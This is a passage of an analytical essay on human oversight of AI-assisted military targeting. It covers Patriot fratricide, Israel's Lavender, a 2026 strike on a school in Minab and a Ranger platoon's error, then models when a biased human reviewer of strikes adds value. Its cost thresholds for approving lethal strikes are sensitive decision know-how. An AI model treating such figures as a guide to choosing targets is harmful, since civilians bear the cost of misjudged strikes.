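During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. Errors in the automated tracking and identification systems started it, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse. A crew that follows such a practice isn't necessarily biased in the psychologists' sense. As Kahn and colleagues point out, if procedures tell soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault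 lies with the senior officers who wrote them.

The same distinction matters for Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender suggested as a target, mainly to check that the person was male. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

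Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, longer reviews would not have fixed the main problem, because a careful analyst who applies a low threshold still approves doubtful targets. Rushed reviews and low thresholds could also both have contributed.

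The third case is the American strike on the girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. According to the news site Common Dreams, Pentagon investigators named flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and excessive reliance on Maven, an AI targeting system built by Palantir, as contributing factors. The site reports this in one sentence of an article on another subject and doesn't explain what the staff relied on Maven for. If this account and CNN's report of ignored warnings are both right, people made both errors, accepting the computer's targets and ignoring its warnings.

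Maven's main attraction is that it saves time and staff. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a widely cited figure for the war with Iran, leave about 86 seconds per decision. This assumes that one team decided on every strike in turn. Ten teams would have more than 14 minutes for each, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, only that a small staff has to trust the software or slow down.

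### Mistakes without machines

People also make fatal mistakes when a machine is right or when none is involved. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement. In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts misread what they were watching.

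In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a battle in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. His men had been fighting for 20 hours, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

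Ramos argues from this that people should stay in charge of lethal decisions in close ground combat. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in the open sea or at high altitude, but that a street full of civilians and hidden enemies calls for judgement that computers lack. He grants that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day, and he wants machines to inform the person making the decision.

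Ramos's own story supports the first half of that position more than the second. He had good judgement, soldiers he describes as elite, and three sources that agreed, and he was still wrong. The snipers and machine-gunners were tired men on the same ridge, probably expecting the enemy in the same place. Their reports may have been little more independent than a second pass by the same camera, and he needed somebody or something that could contradict them.

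The story does support one argument for having a human decide, that somebody must be answerable. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Software can't take responsibility, but that doesn't mean he would have made fewer mistakes than software.

### A reviewer who approves half of the lorries

The weapon on the village road should ask the original reviewer whenever the chance that the vehicle is a launcher lies between about 0.61 and 0.98. Now suppose that the reviewer wrongly approves half of the lorries, because he tends to accept the software's label. He still wrongly rejects 20% of launchers. A wrongful strike still costs 20, a missed launcher 1 and the request itself 0.1, so the expected cost of asking is

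0.1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 × 20 + p × 0.2 × 1 = 10.1 − 9.8p

Holding fire has a lower expected cost than asking if p < 10.1 − 9.8p, which means p is below about 0.94. Striking has a lower expected cost than asking if 20 − 20p < 10.1 − 9.8p, which means p is above about 0.97. Asking is therefore best only when p is between about 0.94 and 0.97.

The table shows how the band shrinks as the reviewer gets worse. The last two columns apply to the 260 flagged vehicles (180 launchers and 80 lorries) in the area where a fifth of heavy vehicles are launchers. The reviewer approves 144 of the 180 launchers in every row.

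| Lorries wrongly approved | Asking is best between | Lorries struck | Chance that an approved vehicle is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.61 and 0.98 | 4 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.85 and 0.98 | 16 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.94 and 0.97 | 40 | 0.78 |
| 70% | Never | 56 | 0.72 |

A flagged vehicle in this area has a 0.69 chance of being a launcher. At that probability, asking the biased reviewer has an expected loss of about 3.3, almost five times that of holding fire. His approval raises the probability only to 0.78, far below the 0.95 needed to justify a strike.

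Half is pessimistic but not absurd. Suppose a reviewer does as well as the volunteers in Holbrook's first experiment, who got 72% of identifications right unaided. He would mistake 28% of lorries for launchers on his own. If the software called the remaining 72% launchers and he deferred to it in 58% of those cases, he would approve another 42% of the lorries, for a total of 70%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the volunteers were less likely to give up correct answers than wrong ones, and less likely to give up civilian identifications than enemy ones.

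Trained people with a clear picture should do much better, but these experiments don't support an error rate of 5%. The cadets misidentified 23% of aircraft in practice, without misleading advice. A reviewer who misjudged 23% of lorries would be worth asking only from about 0.87.

A poor reviewer can still be useful if he can only stop strikes that would otherwise go ahead. Even if he wrongly approves strikes on half of the lorries, he spares the other half. He does harm when the crew sends him cases in which it would otherwise have held fire, because it expects him to catch the mistakes. Designers should therefore keep the threshold for proposing a strike as high as it would be without a reviewer until they have measured how often he approves strikes on lorries.

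### What improves a review

The best-supported remedy is to give reviewers something to check the software against. Kahn and colleagues cite a recent research review that found the most effective designs get people to engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. On the village road, the reviewer needs a photograph of the uncovered side or a patrol report more than the software's reasons for showing "launcher".

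Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's volunteers had already answered before the robot gave its answer, and they still reversed most of their answers when the robot's differed. Requiring reviewers to answer first is worthwhile because it records what they thought before the software influenced them, but they also need evidence they can rely on when the software contradicts them.

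Time and workload affect whether the reviewer can use that evidence. People changed their answers more often in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which allowed less time or hid more of the aircraft. If a unit adds a second reviewer to shorten the queue, he shouldn't see the first reviewer's answer, because he may defer to it. People also tend to feel less responsible for a task they share, and *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a study of hiring software, notes that this happens when they share it with a machine, so it helps if each reviewer knows that nobody after him will catch his mistakes.

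The War on the Rocks commentary proposes a second AI system that would look for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each proposed target. This could have helped Ramos, who had nobody to argue against three agreeing reports. But the commentary warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. A second system trained on the same images as the first would probably miss the same lorries.

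The West Point results are encouraging about training, but a unit shouldn't assume that a course has worked. It could test its reviewers by mixing recorded images of known lorries, all wrongly labelled as launchers, into their practice sessions. This would also keep them alert to an error that good software rarely makes. A reviewer who approves 5% of these lorries has slightly less than a 5% chance of rejecting 59 in a row, so a run that long is fair evidence that his rate is below 5%. If a unit hasn't run such a test, its commander should decide whether to launch as if nobody were reviewing the strikes.
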